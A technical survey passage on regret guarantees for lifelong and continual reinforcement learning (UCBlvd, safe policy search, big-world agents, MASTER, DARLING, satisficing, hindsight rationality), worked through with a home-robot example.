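UCBlvd's regret over K tasks of H steps each is at most of order √((d³ + m·d²)·H⁴·K), and the algorithm plans at most about d·H·log(K/d) times. Here d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and m is the number that describe a task. Suppose a robot runs one-minute errands of 60 steps each for eight hours a day, with d = 10 and m = 5. With constants and logarithms dropped, the regret bound guarantees nothing until the robot has run 5.4 million errands, which takes about 31 years. By then it has planned at most about 8,000 times.

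The theorem rests on several assumptions.

- Tasks are episodes of a fixed length.
- Transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of features that the designer supplies.
- These features can also represent the expected future values that the algorithm computes.
- The designer knows a set of representative tasks whose descriptions can be combined to describe any other task.
- The reward function is known. Learning it multiplies the regret by about √m and the number of planning calls by about m.

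An adversary may choose each starting state based on what the robot has done, so a task can begin wherever the last one ended, and the robot need not be reset between tasks. Amani and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks a glass of water and then has to clean up the mess.

But on each errand, regret compares the robot with the optimal policy starting from the same state, so a robot stuck in the cellar can still have low regret, just as it can do well under PAC bounds.

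### Safety limits on the policy

*Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) combines lifelong learning with safety constraints. Each task has its own policy, with parameters α = L·s, where the table L contains building blocks that all tasks share and s sets how much of each block the task uses. After each round of experience, the algorithm updates L and s, then moves the result into the region where the parameters satisfy A·α ≤ b, a list of linear limits that the designer supplies for each task.

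Over R rounds, regret relative to the best fixed choice of L and s that respects the same limits is of order √R. Amani and colleagues point out that this bound covers only a linearised version of the difference in value, so low regret does not directly mean that the robot earns nearly as much reward as it could.

The constraint covers the policy's parameters, not the states the robot visits. For the balancing robot, it could limit K to the range that keeps the robot stable, but disturbances could still tip the robot too far. The designer also has to know which parameters are safe, and that range would be wrong if the motor were wired backwards.

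Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated quadrotors that differed in their inertia. It started better and learned faster than an ordinary policy-search method and an earlier lifelong one. With safety limits, its parameters were in the permitted region after one observation of the task, while the other methods needed 545 and 510. Those methods ignore the limits, so the comparison shows that the correction works, but not that the quadrotors flew safely. One observation in these experiments was 50 trajectories of 150 steps, so a quadrotor with an unsafe initial policy could crash repeatedly before the first correction.

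### Finding what tasks have in common

Some newer work concerns learners that must discover the shared structure for themselves. Duong, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Task Diversity*, study linear bandits, in which each choice earns a reward that depends linearly on its d features and has no effect on later choices. All tasks depend on the same m combinations of features, but the learner does not know which. Earlier work usually assumed that the tasks were diverse enough to reveal these combinations early on. Without that assumption, their regret bound for N tasks of τ choices each is of order

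N·m·√τ + N^(2/3)·τ^(2/3)·d·m^(1/3) + N·d² + τ·m·d,

compared with N·d·√τ for learning every task separately. With 20 features, two shared combinations and 10,000 choices per task, the new bound becomes the lower of the two after about 1,300 tasks. After 10,000 tasks, it is about 40% lower. A robot's actions do affect its later choices, so its problem is harder.

*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) covers much more general kinds of shared structure, but its worked examples are classification and regression, not control. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) treats sequential decisions and finds that learning M tasks with a shared representation takes far less data than learning each one separately. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*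 (2026) bounds regret by the error in estimating rewards that have a shared low-rank structure. These last two papers concern multi-task learning, which usually assumes that the tasks are available from the beginning.

Two papers from 2025 address continual reinforcement learning directly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* proves a regret bound that grows only as √(log T), but the bound applies to the weights of the agent's world model, not the reward the agent earns. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* reports strong performance on sequences of up to 50 tasks. Its regret bound contains a factor of K^(4/3) for K tasks, which the paper calls sublinear, although K^(4/3) grows faster than K.

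### The cost of a promise for every task

An owner might want a robot that does well on any task they could think of, not just on average over the tasks that arrive. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its world.

In this setting, the agent receives a goal of up to n sub-goals to complete in order, such as reaching the kitchen, then picking up a cup, then reaching the bedroom. A goal can also offer a choice between two such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its probability of success on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The world must be a finite MDP with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

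The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that offer a choice. For example, the robot's first action may be a bet on whether a door will open on more than 70 of 100 tries, and the robot succeeds if the bet is right. Its choice shows which outcome is more likely. Repeating the bet with other thresholds reveals roughly how often the door opens. The robot's policy contains this information even if the robot never uses a model of its environment to plan.

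If the door opens 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 sub-goals must encode that probability to within six percentage points. Reducing the standard error to six points takes about 45 tries. Trying each of the home robot's 1,024,000 state-action pairs 45 times would take 46 million steps, or more than four years, not counting travel. Goals ten times as long require about ten times as many tries.

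The theorem does not require the robot to gather this knowledge by trial and error. Engineers, simulation or regularities in the house could provide much of it. But Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where learning such a model is infeasible, nobody can guarantee that the agent will do well on long tasks it has not practised. It will have to keep learning, and can do so only as fast as it can act.

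A weaker guarantee does not necessarily remove this requirement. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues could still recover the transition probabilities from agents that did well only on average and failed completely on some goals. The average error shrank roughly as 1/√n. The only exception is a guarantee about immediate results, since they prove that an agent can be optimal for goals that depend on its next step even when its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

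A robot that meets its guarantee on long goals may still not have learned about rare events. If its wheels slip on one move in a thousand, the theorem allows an error nearly five times that probability, for the same goals and failure rate. The robot could therefore do well on every task by this measure without having learned that its wheels can slip.

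## Agents too small to represent the optimal policy

An agent that did well on every long task would have to contain an accurate model of its world, and a real house may be too complicated for a robot to model accurately. The home robot's world has ten true-or-false facts and 102,400 states, and a table that lists the best action for each state takes about 43 kilobytes. With forty facts, the table takes 46 terabytes. With 300, the house has more states than the observable universe has atoms. Regularities can shorten the table once somebody finds them.

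Javed and Sutton (2024) call the general claim the big world hypothesis. According to a talk summary by the Canadian institute Amii, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the world in many problems is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the optimal policy even with unlimited data. Demski and Garrabrant give a further reason in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent that is part of its world must be smaller than that world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning fails if the true world is too large to be among those the agent considers possible. This would be a problem for Kosoy's agent, which has a finite list of hypotheses.

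If the robot cannot represent any policy that earns as much reward as the optimal one, its regret against the optimal policy may keep growing in proportion to time. A useful guarantee must then compare the robot with a policy that is easier to match, or allow for the information the robot's memory leaves out.

### Learning from a summary of the past

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) proves a regret bound that does not depend on the size of the world. The world need not be an MDP, so the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent is never reset and does not know how long it will run.

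The agent cannot store its whole history, so it keeps a summary called the agent state. (Dong and colleagues call this part of the agent's memory the aleatoric state.) After each step, a fixed rule chosen by the designer computes the new agent state from the old one, the action and the observation. For example, a home robot that remembered only its current place would have 100 agent states.

The algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of future discounted reward for each agent state s and action a. It plans over a horizon of τ = 1/(1−γ) steps and repeats the following.

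1. Take the action with the highest estimate in the current agent state s.
2. Observe the result, compute the reward r and the next agent state s′, and add 1 to N(s, a), the number of times the agent has tried this pair.
3. Move Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) + β/√N(s, a). The fraction of the way shrinks as N grows.
4. If Q(s, a) is now above τ, reduce it to τ, the most that any policy could earn.
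5. At steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, lengthen the horizon to t^(1/5), where t is the current step. Raise every estimate by the same amount and set all counts back to zero.

The bonus β/√N favors rarely tried actions, much as the confidence intervals in UCRL2 do. The planning horizon grows very slowly. The home robot plans about 25 seconds ahead after a year and about 40 seconds ahead after ten years. It would need 95 million working years to plan 1,000 steps ahead, which is the diameter of its house.

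### The bound

The theorem uses two quantities.

- **Averaging time.** The averaging time τ_π of a policy π is the smallest number such that, from any history, the policy's expected average reward over T steps is within τ_π/T of its long-run average. If τ_π is 1,000, a trial of 10,000 steps gives an expected average within 0.1 of the long-run one.
- **Distortion.** Take two histories that leave the robot in the same agent state, and compare the best discounted value it could get after each if it took the same next action. The distortion Δ is the largest such difference, over all planning horizons of at least τ_π.

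For every policy π and every number of steps T,

regret ≤ (120·√(SA·log(2T²)) + 5τ_π) · T^(4/5) + 3Δ·T + (54·SA + 18·log T) · T^(1/5) + 2τ_π⁵.

S is the number of agent states, and A is the number of actions. The bound does not depend on the number of states in the world, which can be infinite. A similar bound holds against the optimal policy, with 4Δ in place of 3Δ. In that bound, τ_π is the averaging time of the best policy that acts on the agent state alone, so the bound does not depend on how long the optimal policy takes to evaluate.

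As T grows, the average loss per step falls to at most 4Δ. Dong and colleagues show that in some worlds, no policy that uses only the agent state can lose less than Δ per step, so the algorithm's guarantee is within a factor of four of the best possible. Some common approximate planning methods can lose about τ_π·Δ per step. With an averaging time of 1,000 and a distortion of 0.001, they could lose all the reward, while this algorithm would eventually lose at most 0.4% of it.

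The table shows how long the home robot would need if its summary lost nothing that matters (Δ = 0).

| Agent states | Averaging time | Steps until the average loss is 0.1 (constants and logarithms dropped) | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102,400 | 1,000 | 3 × 10²¹ | 310 trillion |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10²⁰ | 11 trillion |
| 100 | 10 | 10¹³ | 1.2 million |

A smaller memory helps, but a comparator that is quick to evaluate helps far more. Dong and colleagues suspect that a better algorithm could improve on the T^(4/5) rate. They also say that regret bounds of this kind "tend to be very weak" as predictions of actual performance.

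The distortion term is a greater obstacle in a house. Δ is a difference in total future reward, but the bound counts it on every step because the robot might confuse the same two situations every second. Suppose the summary omits whether the hall door is shut, and a shut door forces a 30-second detour that loses 0.6 reward per second. Δ is then about 18, and the bound allows a loss of 72 per step, although the robot can lose at most 1. The bound would be the same if the door were shut only once a month. The term 3Δ·T remains even when the comparator is limited to policies that use the same agent state. Unless the summary loses almost nothing, the theorem therefore does not guarantee that the robot will come close to the best policy it can represent.

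The guarantee allows any world, but it doesn't cover traps. If a robot falls down a staircase that it can't climb, every policy earns nothing from then on. A policy with a finite averaging time must have the same long-run average reward from every history, including one that ends at the bottom of the staircase, so its average is zero. The robot can therefore do as well as such a policy without earning anything.

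### A service station with a reputation

Dong and colleagues test their approach on a simulated service station that serves one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. The slow mode is free and has a 50% chance of finishing on each step, while the fast mode costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one. The chance that a new customer arrives depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. If all twelve took one step, a new customer arrives as soon as the previous one leaves. If any took longer, the chance drops to about 10% per step.

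The agent state records only whether a customer is present. Always using the fast mode earns the most, $0.50 per step, while always using the slow mode earns about $0.09.

Two simpler agents start in the slow mode and never switch permanently to the fast one. One estimates the arrival rate and assumes it will stay the same. The other also tries the fast mode occasionally to see whether profit rises, but a few fast services do not repair the station's reputation. Even if an agent used the fast mode half the time, its last twelve services would all have been quick only about 3% of the time. The optimistic Q-learning agent eventually learned to outperform both.

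The regret bound does not explain this success. After one slow service, the station needs a dozen quick ones to restore its reputation, which costs over $50 in lost profit. The agent state doesn't show whether the reputation is good or bad, so the distortion is also above $50, and the bound guarantees nothing. The successful agent also used settings that Dong and colleagues tuned, and it took far longer to improve with the settings from the theorem.

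### When the best agents never stop learning

A small agent may have to keep learning even in a world whose rules never change. Suppose people crowd the left corridor every morning and the right one every afternoon. The faster corridor then changes twice a day, and a robot without a clock will be slow half the time if it settles on either one.

Abel, Precup and colleagues give a general definition of such cases. They start with a set of base behaviours, such as "always go left" and "always go right", and a learning rule that chooses one of them after each new experience. They prove that any agent's behaviour can be described as this kind of switching, for infinitely many choices of the set. An agent counts as able to stop learning if it can reach a point after which it follows a single base behaviour forever. Otherwise, it is a continual learner. A problem counts as continual reinforcement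 learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

One example from Abel and colleagues is a grid with ten possible layouts of walls and rewards. On each step, the layout has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, and the agent does not see which layout it is in. At the home robot's pace, the layout would change about every 17 minutes on average. The base behaviours are policies that take the action with the highest estimated value, except for a 15% chance of acting at random. Each layout has its own optimal policy, so an agent that settles on one will have the wrong policy after the next change. Abel and colleagues compared a Q-learning agent that always gave new data the same weight with one that gradually reduced this weight to zero. Over 250 runs, the first earned more reward on average, which they call unsurprising.

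The definition depends on the choice of base behaviours. If the robot has a clock, the designer can add "right in the morning, left in the afternoon" to the base behaviours. The robot can then settle on that behaviour, and the same house is no longer a continual learning problem. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the choice is rarely arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computation determine what a designer can build.

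The definition also does not require a continual learner to learn well, so meeting it does not guarantee any level of performance. A robot that alternates between the corridors regardless of how long each takes qualifies, because it never settles on either.

### Can the robot reach the optimal policy?

Behdin and colleagues propose a practical test for deployed systems, based on whether the agent can reach the optimal policy with the memory, data, time and computing power it has. If it can, it can stop learning once it has found that policy, as the program that solved checkers did. If it can't, and it still receives a reward signal, they argue that it should learn for as long as it is in use.

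The home robot fails this test because it lacks experience. Its optimal policy fits into 43 kilobytes, but the lower bound for the problem R-MAX solves suggests that learning a near-optimal policy could take 970 years. A robot in a real house would probably run out of both memory and time.

Failing the test does not prove that endless learning is worthwhile. If the house stays the same and the agent state contains nearly everything relevant, the robot could find the best policy for that agent state and keep it. Behdin and colleagues reply that continued learning can help even then. They cite earlier work in a stationary world, where an agent that kept adjusting beat one that settled on a fixed policy. The observations in that work did not reveal the full state, as with the robot that has no clock.

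In their own experiment, Behdin and colleagues had an agent swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while rust gradually stiffened the joint. The agent learned during a single run of 250,000 steps without resets. They copied its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum, but got worse on the rusting one because they had not learned to push hard enough. This supports continued learning when a machine wears out, but it does not isolate the effect of a small memory, since an agent that could measure the friction might manage with a fixed policy.

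The most serious objection to letting a robot keep learning is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes. They recommend monitoring the learner in use and keeping a fallback policy ready. They show that freezing a policy has risks, but not that these are greater than the risks of letting a robot experiment, for example near a staircase.

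### Measuring how small an agent is

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2023) models a small agent by limiting how much information it can retain about its history. Suppose the robot can store eight bits about where things are, and the keys, the remote control and the owner's glasses can each be in any of 16 places. Each location takes four bits, so the robot can remember only two of the three. If the owner needs the keys in the morning and the remote in the evening, the robot should forget where the keys are after breakfast and use the space for the remote. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) says that such an agent must "ingest, retain, and eject the right information". If it stopped doing so, the locations in its memory would soon be out of date.

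Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that such a limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases that can be solved mathematically. For example, the size of a neural network limits what it can store but does not show how much of its past it has retained. They also argue that an imposed limit prevents researchers from benefiting from larger agents, which have driven much of the progress in machine learning.

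Their alternative is to make the agent part of the environment. They give the example of Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite region could in principle contain an agent. The cells at the edge of the region carry the agent's observations and actions. The grid is larger than any such region, and there are sequences of behaviour that the agent cannot produce.

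Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future observations and actions, minus the length of the shortest program that does so with access to its past ones. If the next 1,000 symbols are all zeros, both programs are short and interactivity is close to zero. If they are coin flips, both programs are long and interactivity is again about zero. It is high only if the future is complex but the past makes it predictable. An agent's capacity provably limits the interactivity it can reach.

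No program can compute K in general, so they use prediction errors instead. The score becomes the error of a predictor that has stopped learning minus the error of one that keeps learning. They prove that an agent maximising this score does worse if it stops learning. This is nearly true by definition, since the two errors are equal once the predictor stops changing.

In the experiment, an agent observed only its own actions. Deep linear networks maintained a high score, and larger ones scored higher, while the scores of networks with a common nonlinear design collapsed. The experiment tests whether an algorithm can keep adapting, but not whether its behaviour is useful. A robot asked to make tea could get a high score by instead waving its arm in an elaborate pattern it had recorded earlier.

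### How long to keep exploring

*Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a simple world in which learning more can always increase the rate at which an agent earns reward. An optimal agent in this world therefore never loses its tendency to explore.

Suppose that each day of practice adds 1 to what a robot earns on every later working day. A robot that practises for only the first 100 days earns 100 a day afterwards. One that practises every other day earns 500 per working day after 1,000 days and keeps improving. Whatever day a robot stops practising, it would do better to stop later if it lives long enough.

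This depends on rewards having no upper limit. The home robot's reward is at most 1 per step, so it can make at most 100 improvements of 0.01 each. In a house that stays the same, the benefit of exploring must eventually shrink, and a robot with a limited life should stop exploring long before it finds the best way to do everything.

Russo and Van Roy (2022), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, formalise this idea with satisficing regret. The designer chooses an acceptable shortfall D, and satisficing regret compares the agent's reward with the best action's reward minus D. The agent then only needs to find a good enough action, which can take much less information than finding the best one.

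Suppose the robot has 10,000 ways to grasp a cup, and a sensor shows how good a grasp is after a single try. If the robot tries 150 grasps at random, the probability that at least one is in the best 2% is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. 150 tries would also be enough if there were a million grasps. To be certain of finding the best grasp, the robot has to try them all.

If the quality of the grasps is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot loses about 5,000 in reward during the full search and 75 during the short one. After the short search, it loses another 0.0066 per grasp on average because it isn't using the best grasp. The full search becomes the better choice only after about 744,000 grasps, or ten years at 200 grasps a day.

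Algorithms that aim for the best action can therefore waste a lot of time. Thompson sampling, a popular method, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. After 150 tries, there is only a 1.5% chance that the robot has tried the best grasp, so it would choose an untried one about 98% of the time. Russo and Van Roy's version aims for a satisfactory action instead and can settle on one much sooner.

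The example optimistically assumes that one try reveals how good a grasp is. If the robot sees only whether the cup stays in its gripper, a grasp that works 98% of the time and one that works 80% of the time will both succeed on their first try 78% of the time. The robot would then have to repeat the promising grasps to tell them apart.

### When good enough is still bad

A grasp in the best 2% is only good relative to other grasps. If only one grasp in 1,000 can hold a wet glass, 150 random tries have a 14% chance of finding one, so the robot may well end up with a grasp in the best 2% that still drops the glass.

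The search can also do damage. If 1% of the grasps break a glass, 150 random tries have a 78% chance of breaking at least one glass. Trying every grasp would break 100 glasses, so stopping early reduces the damage, but satisficing regret does not limit it separately.

A comparator that is limited by the robot's memory raises a similar problem. Suppose the robot wipes the hob once a day, and its agent state does not record whether the hob is hot. Wiping a cool hob gives a reward of 1, wiping a hot one scorches the cloth and gives −10, and the hob is hot on 5% of these occasions. Wiping is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average, and leaving the hob alone is worth 0, so the best policy the robot can represent is to wipe every time. A robot with no regret against that policy still scorches about 18 cloths a year, and one of them could start a fire. One more bit of memory, recording whether anyone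 has cooked in the last hour, would prevent most of the scorching.

A larger penalty for scorching would make the robot avoid the hob, which is safe but leaves the hob dirty. The penalty also helps only against dangers that somebody has thought of, as do the engineer's value estimates for R-MAX. A designer who had thought of this danger could have added the missing bit instead.

An owner could instead set an absolute standard, such as at most one broken glass a year. The robot may then find that none of the policies it can represent meets this standard. If so, it should leave the job to the owner, even if it has found the best of them.

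## A changing world: regret without a fixed optimum

If the family stacks boxes in the left corridor every winter, the robot should go right in winter and left in summer, so no single choice of corridor is a sensible comparator for its whole life. We can instead compare the robot with the best policy at each moment, or ask whether some simple change to its own behaviour would have served it better in the situations it met.

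### The best policy at each moment

Dynamic regret over T steps is

(ρ*₁ − r₁) + (ρ*₂ − r₂) + … + (ρ*_T − r_T),

where r_t is the reward at step t, and ρ*_t is the highest average reward per step that any policy could earn if the rules at step t lasted forever. If the rules never change, this is the regret that UCRL2 limits.

The lowest achievable dynamic regret depends on how much the house changes. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, measure this change with a quantity often called the variation budget, B. Each step adds to B the largest change in any expected reward plus the largest total change in the transition probabilities of any state-action pair. If a door that used to open on 90% of tries now opens on 40%, the probability that it opens falls by 0.5 and the probability that it stays shut rises by 0.5, so B grows by 1. Because only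 the largest changes on each step count, rearranging the whole house overnight adds at most 3 to B, while making the same alterations one per night could add far more.

The best possible rate for dynamic regret is T^(2/3)·B^(1/3). With a constant of 1, the average loss per step is then (B/T)^(1/3). In a year with B = 100, the home robot loses about 0.02 per step. With B = 10,500, a change of 0.001 on every step, it loses about 0.1. If the changes are few and abrupt, the bound √(LT) is lower, where L is the number of changes plus one. For 100 abrupt changes in a year, this bound gives a loss of 0.003 per step.

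These losses do not shrink as the robot gets older. If the house changes by 100 every year, B grows in proportion to T, so B/T stays constant and the bound allows the same loss in the tenth year as in the first.

No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose the robot has two ways to open a jar, one of which works 60% of the time and the other 50%, and every 100 steps a coin toss decides which is which. Telling 60% from 50% takes at least about 100 tries, so by the time the robot has a reasonable idea which method is better, there has been another toss. It keeps choosing the worse method on a large share of steps throughout its life, even though B grows by at most 0.001 per step. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) concludes that under continuous gradual change, regret can be sublinear only if the changes die down quickly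 enough, but the robot's owner cannot promise that they will.

### MASTER: learners on several time scales

A robot that knew B in advance could decide how quickly to discard old data. Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, needs neither B nor L. It runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, which must be optimistic, like UCRL2, and must output an upper estimate of the reward the best policy can earn.

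1. Divide time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on.
2. At the start of each block, schedule one copy of the algorithm for the whole block, and shorter copies at random. In a block of 16 steps, each quarter typically gets its own copy with a probability of 1/2, and each single step with a probability of 1/4.
3. On every step, let the shortest scheduled copy choose the action and learn from the result. Pause the others.
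4. After every step, run two tests for change. If either detects one, discard everything and start again with a block of one step.

The decline test compares the rewards in the current block with the upper estimates. If the rewards are much lower on average, the house has probably got worse. This is the easier kind of change to notice, because the robot has been using the policy that stopped working.

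Improvements are harder to notice. When the family clears the boxes from the left corridor in spring, a robot that has settled on the right one has no reason to check the left one. But a new copy starts without memory of the boxes, so it tries both corridors. When a copy finishes, the improvement test compares its average reward with the lowest upper estimate so far in the block. If the copy did much better than this supposed maximum, some policy must have improved. Short copies can find large changes quickly, and long copies can find small ones.

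Wei and Luo also give a version, based on UCRL2, for a robot that lives one life without resets. Combining data from before and after a change can produce a model in which the values of states differ by more than the true diameter allows. This version therefore widens the confidence intervals until the differences are acceptable, and restarts if it has to widen them too much.

For such a robot, the stated bound reaches the best rate if the designer knows the largest diameter the house will ever have. If the designer instead knows B or L, the bound matches the corresponding rate. With none of this knowledge, the bound has an extra term of order T^(3/4). The constant is also far larger than 1, because the full bound multiplies T^(2/3)·B^(1/3) by D·S^(2/3)·A^(1/3), which is about 4.7 million for the home robot. With B = 100, the bound allows a loss of 100,000 per step in the first year, although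 the robot can lose at most 1 per step.

### Why the tests stay silent

MASTER's tests allow a margin for bad luck, and Gerogiannis and colleagues found the margin so wide that the tests cannot work in any practical run. For a copy that runs through all T steps, the improvement test requires a difference of at least

54 · (log₂T + 1) · log(T/δ) / √T,

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. Over the home robot's first year, this is at least 6.5 even with δ close to 1. The margin for the decline test is a third of that, or about 2.2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no average can differ from an estimate by more than 1.

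They prove that both tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps, or 118 working years. By the same formula, the decline test alone could trigger after about 80 million steps, or nearly eight years, but only if rewards fell from the maximum to zero and δ were close to 1. MASTER's regret bound also exceeds the number of steps until at least 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 38 million years for the home robot. These figures are for simpler problems than a whole house. In the version for a robot without resets, the margins also grow with the diameter and the number of states.

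In simulations, Gerogiannis and colleagues gave the learner five choices whose average rewards changed over time, and ran each setting 4,000 times, with 100,000 steps per run. The number of changes ranged from about ten to several thousand. MASTER detected none of these changes. It performed about as well as an algorithm that discards its data at random on 5% of steps.

Another algorithm, GLRklUCB, compares the data before and after each possible moment of change. With ten changes, it flagged an average of 8.3 when the changes were fairly large, but only 1.2 in a harder setting where the worst choice became slightly better than the previous best one. Missing a change in the harder setting adds much regret only if the small difference accumulates over a long time.

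The rates themselves are now in doubt. In *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), the same researchers report an error in Wei and Luo's proof, which treats the probability that MASTER schedules a copy at a given time as independent of whether a restart has already happened. They doubt there is an easy fix and say the bound could be invalid unless someone proves it in a completely different way. They are also proposing a rival algorithm, so an independent check would be welcome. Until then, it is safer to treat the rates as unproven for MASTER.

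### Looking for changes directly

DARLING separates learning from detecting changes. Most of the time, an ordinary algorithm learns and acts. At regular intervals, the agent acts at random for an episode and uses the results only to detect change. It keeps a separate record of the rewards and next states for every state-action pair at every step of the episode. If two averages, one before some moment and one after it, fit a record much better than a single average, the agent restarts its learning.

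For N changes over T episodes of H steps each, the regret is of order √(SAH³NT), which matches a lower bound that the paper proves. The proof assumes that the changes are far enough apart to detect, and that random actions reach every state with at least some fixed probability at every step. In tests on ten simulated problems, DARLING earned more reward than the competing methods, even though nearly all the tests violated these assumptions. The tests lasted 50,000 episodes and had up to 659 changes on average.

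The home robot would struggle to use this method, because collecting even one new record per state-action pair takes at least 36 working days of probing. Acting at random is also dangerous near a staircase. DARLING learns in episodes, and extending it to one endless life is left for future work.

Structure in the rewards can reduce how much an agent has to probe. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies bandits, problems in which choices do not affect later situations. If the reward depends linearly on ten features of a choice, the agent has to probe only ten suitably different choices to detect any sufficiently large change, however many choices it has. The guarantee again requires changes to be detectable and far enough apart. A house in which something drifts every day does not reliably meet either condition.

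### Judging a robot in the situations it meets

Bowling and Elelimy would change the standard instead of the algorithm. They argue that four foundations of reinforcement learning conflict with the aim of learning forever.

- **The Markov decision process.** It usually comes with the assumption that an agent can return to earlier states. In reality, they write, "You, the reader, can never revisit the state before you read these words."
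- **The search for a finished product.** Researchers train an agent to obtain an optimal policy or some other fixed result, then test that result. If such a policy existed and the agent found it, there would be nothing left to learn.
- **The expected sum of rewards.** Estimating an expected value for a whole life requires living it many times from the same start, or being able to undo the effects of earlier actions.
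- **Episodic test environments.** Most benchmarks reset the agent, and researchers often cut even naturally endless tasks into episodes. An algorithm that keeps learning then has little chance to show an advantage.

They add that these habits support one another. A researcher who wants an optimal policy needs a model in which one exists and a benchmark in which an agent can find it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, had similarly proposed treating learning as endless adaptation instead of a search for a solution and asked whether regret would still be a suitable tool.

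Bowling and Elelimy's alternative is hindsight rationality. As in Abel and Precup's definition of continual learning, a learning rule σ keeps picking from a set of policies. A deviation φ is a systematic change to those picks, such as "whenever you would go left, go right". Its regret is

(1/T) · Σ ( E[G_t | φ(σ), h_t] − E[G_t | σ, h_t] ), summed over t = 1 to T,

with G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^H·r_{t+H}.

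Here h_t is everything that has happened to the agent up to step t, and G_t is the discounted reward over the next H steps, where H is large enough that later rewards hardly count. E[G_t | σ, h_t] is the expected value of G_t if the agent keeps following σ from step t, and E[G_t | φ(σ), h_t] is its expected value if the agent applies the deviation φ from then on. The agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if none of them has positive average regret in the long run, whatever the environment.

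### Two policies and three situations

Suppose the robot can go left or right on each of three deliveries, which are far enough apart that their rewards do not overlap. The numbers are the expected returns.

| Situation | Left | Right | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children playing in the left corridor | 2 | 8 | Left: 2 |
| Nobody at home | 9 | 6 | Left: 9 |
| A bucket in the left corridor | 3 | 7 | Right: 7 |
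| Total | 14 | 21 | 18 |

The robot would have earned 21 instead of 18 under the deviation "always go right", so the regret for that deviation is (21 − 18)/3 = 1 per delivery. It would have earned 14 under "always go left", a regret of −1.33, and 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 by swapping every choice, a regret of −0.33. If the regret for "always go right" stays at 1 over thousands of deliveries, the robot has failed to learn a simple improvement from its experience.

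Choosing the best corridor every time would have earned 24, so the robot's dynamic regret, which compares it with the best policy at each moment, is 2 per delivery. Deviation regret is a weaker test, but a robot can pass it in worlds where low dynamic regret is impossible. Suppose a coin toss on every step decides which of two buttons gives a reward of 1. The best button at each moment earns 1 per step and no robot can average more than 0.5, so dynamic regret grows by 0.5 per step. Always pressing the same button also averages 0.5, so a robot that presses buttons at random has no deviation regret.

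Bowling and Elelimy define this standard without giving an algorithm that meets it. They suggest that it could guide the design of one.

### Three objections

Deviation regret depends on the returns in the columns that the robot did not choose, which nobody observes. Bowling and Elelimy argue that the robot can estimate these returns if its choices are partly random. Suppose it goes right with a probability of 10% and earns 8 when it does. It records 8/0.1 = 80 for the right corridor whenever it goes right, and 0 whenever it goes left. These records average 8, the correct value.

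This works well for a single choice but much worse for a long series of them. Suppose the robot makes a new choice at every step and has a 90% chance of doing what the other policy would do. It will then follow that policy for all 230 steps of the horizon used for R-MAX about once in 33 billion attempts. The reply also works only if the robot acts randomly enough to sample the alternatives, including those near the stairs.

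Another objection is that a deviation would have led to different situations. If the robot had always gone right, the children might have moved to the right corridor. Policy regret accounts for this by evaluating the comparator in the situations its own choices would have produced from the beginning. Bowling and Elelimy deliberately leave out these situations, which cannot be observed, and measure how much the agent would prefer to have applied the deviation in the situations it actually faced. They point out that researchers already make a similar choice when they evaluate one policy on the states that another visited. They also note that in some settings, an agent that eliminates regret for fixed policies also eliminates policy regret.

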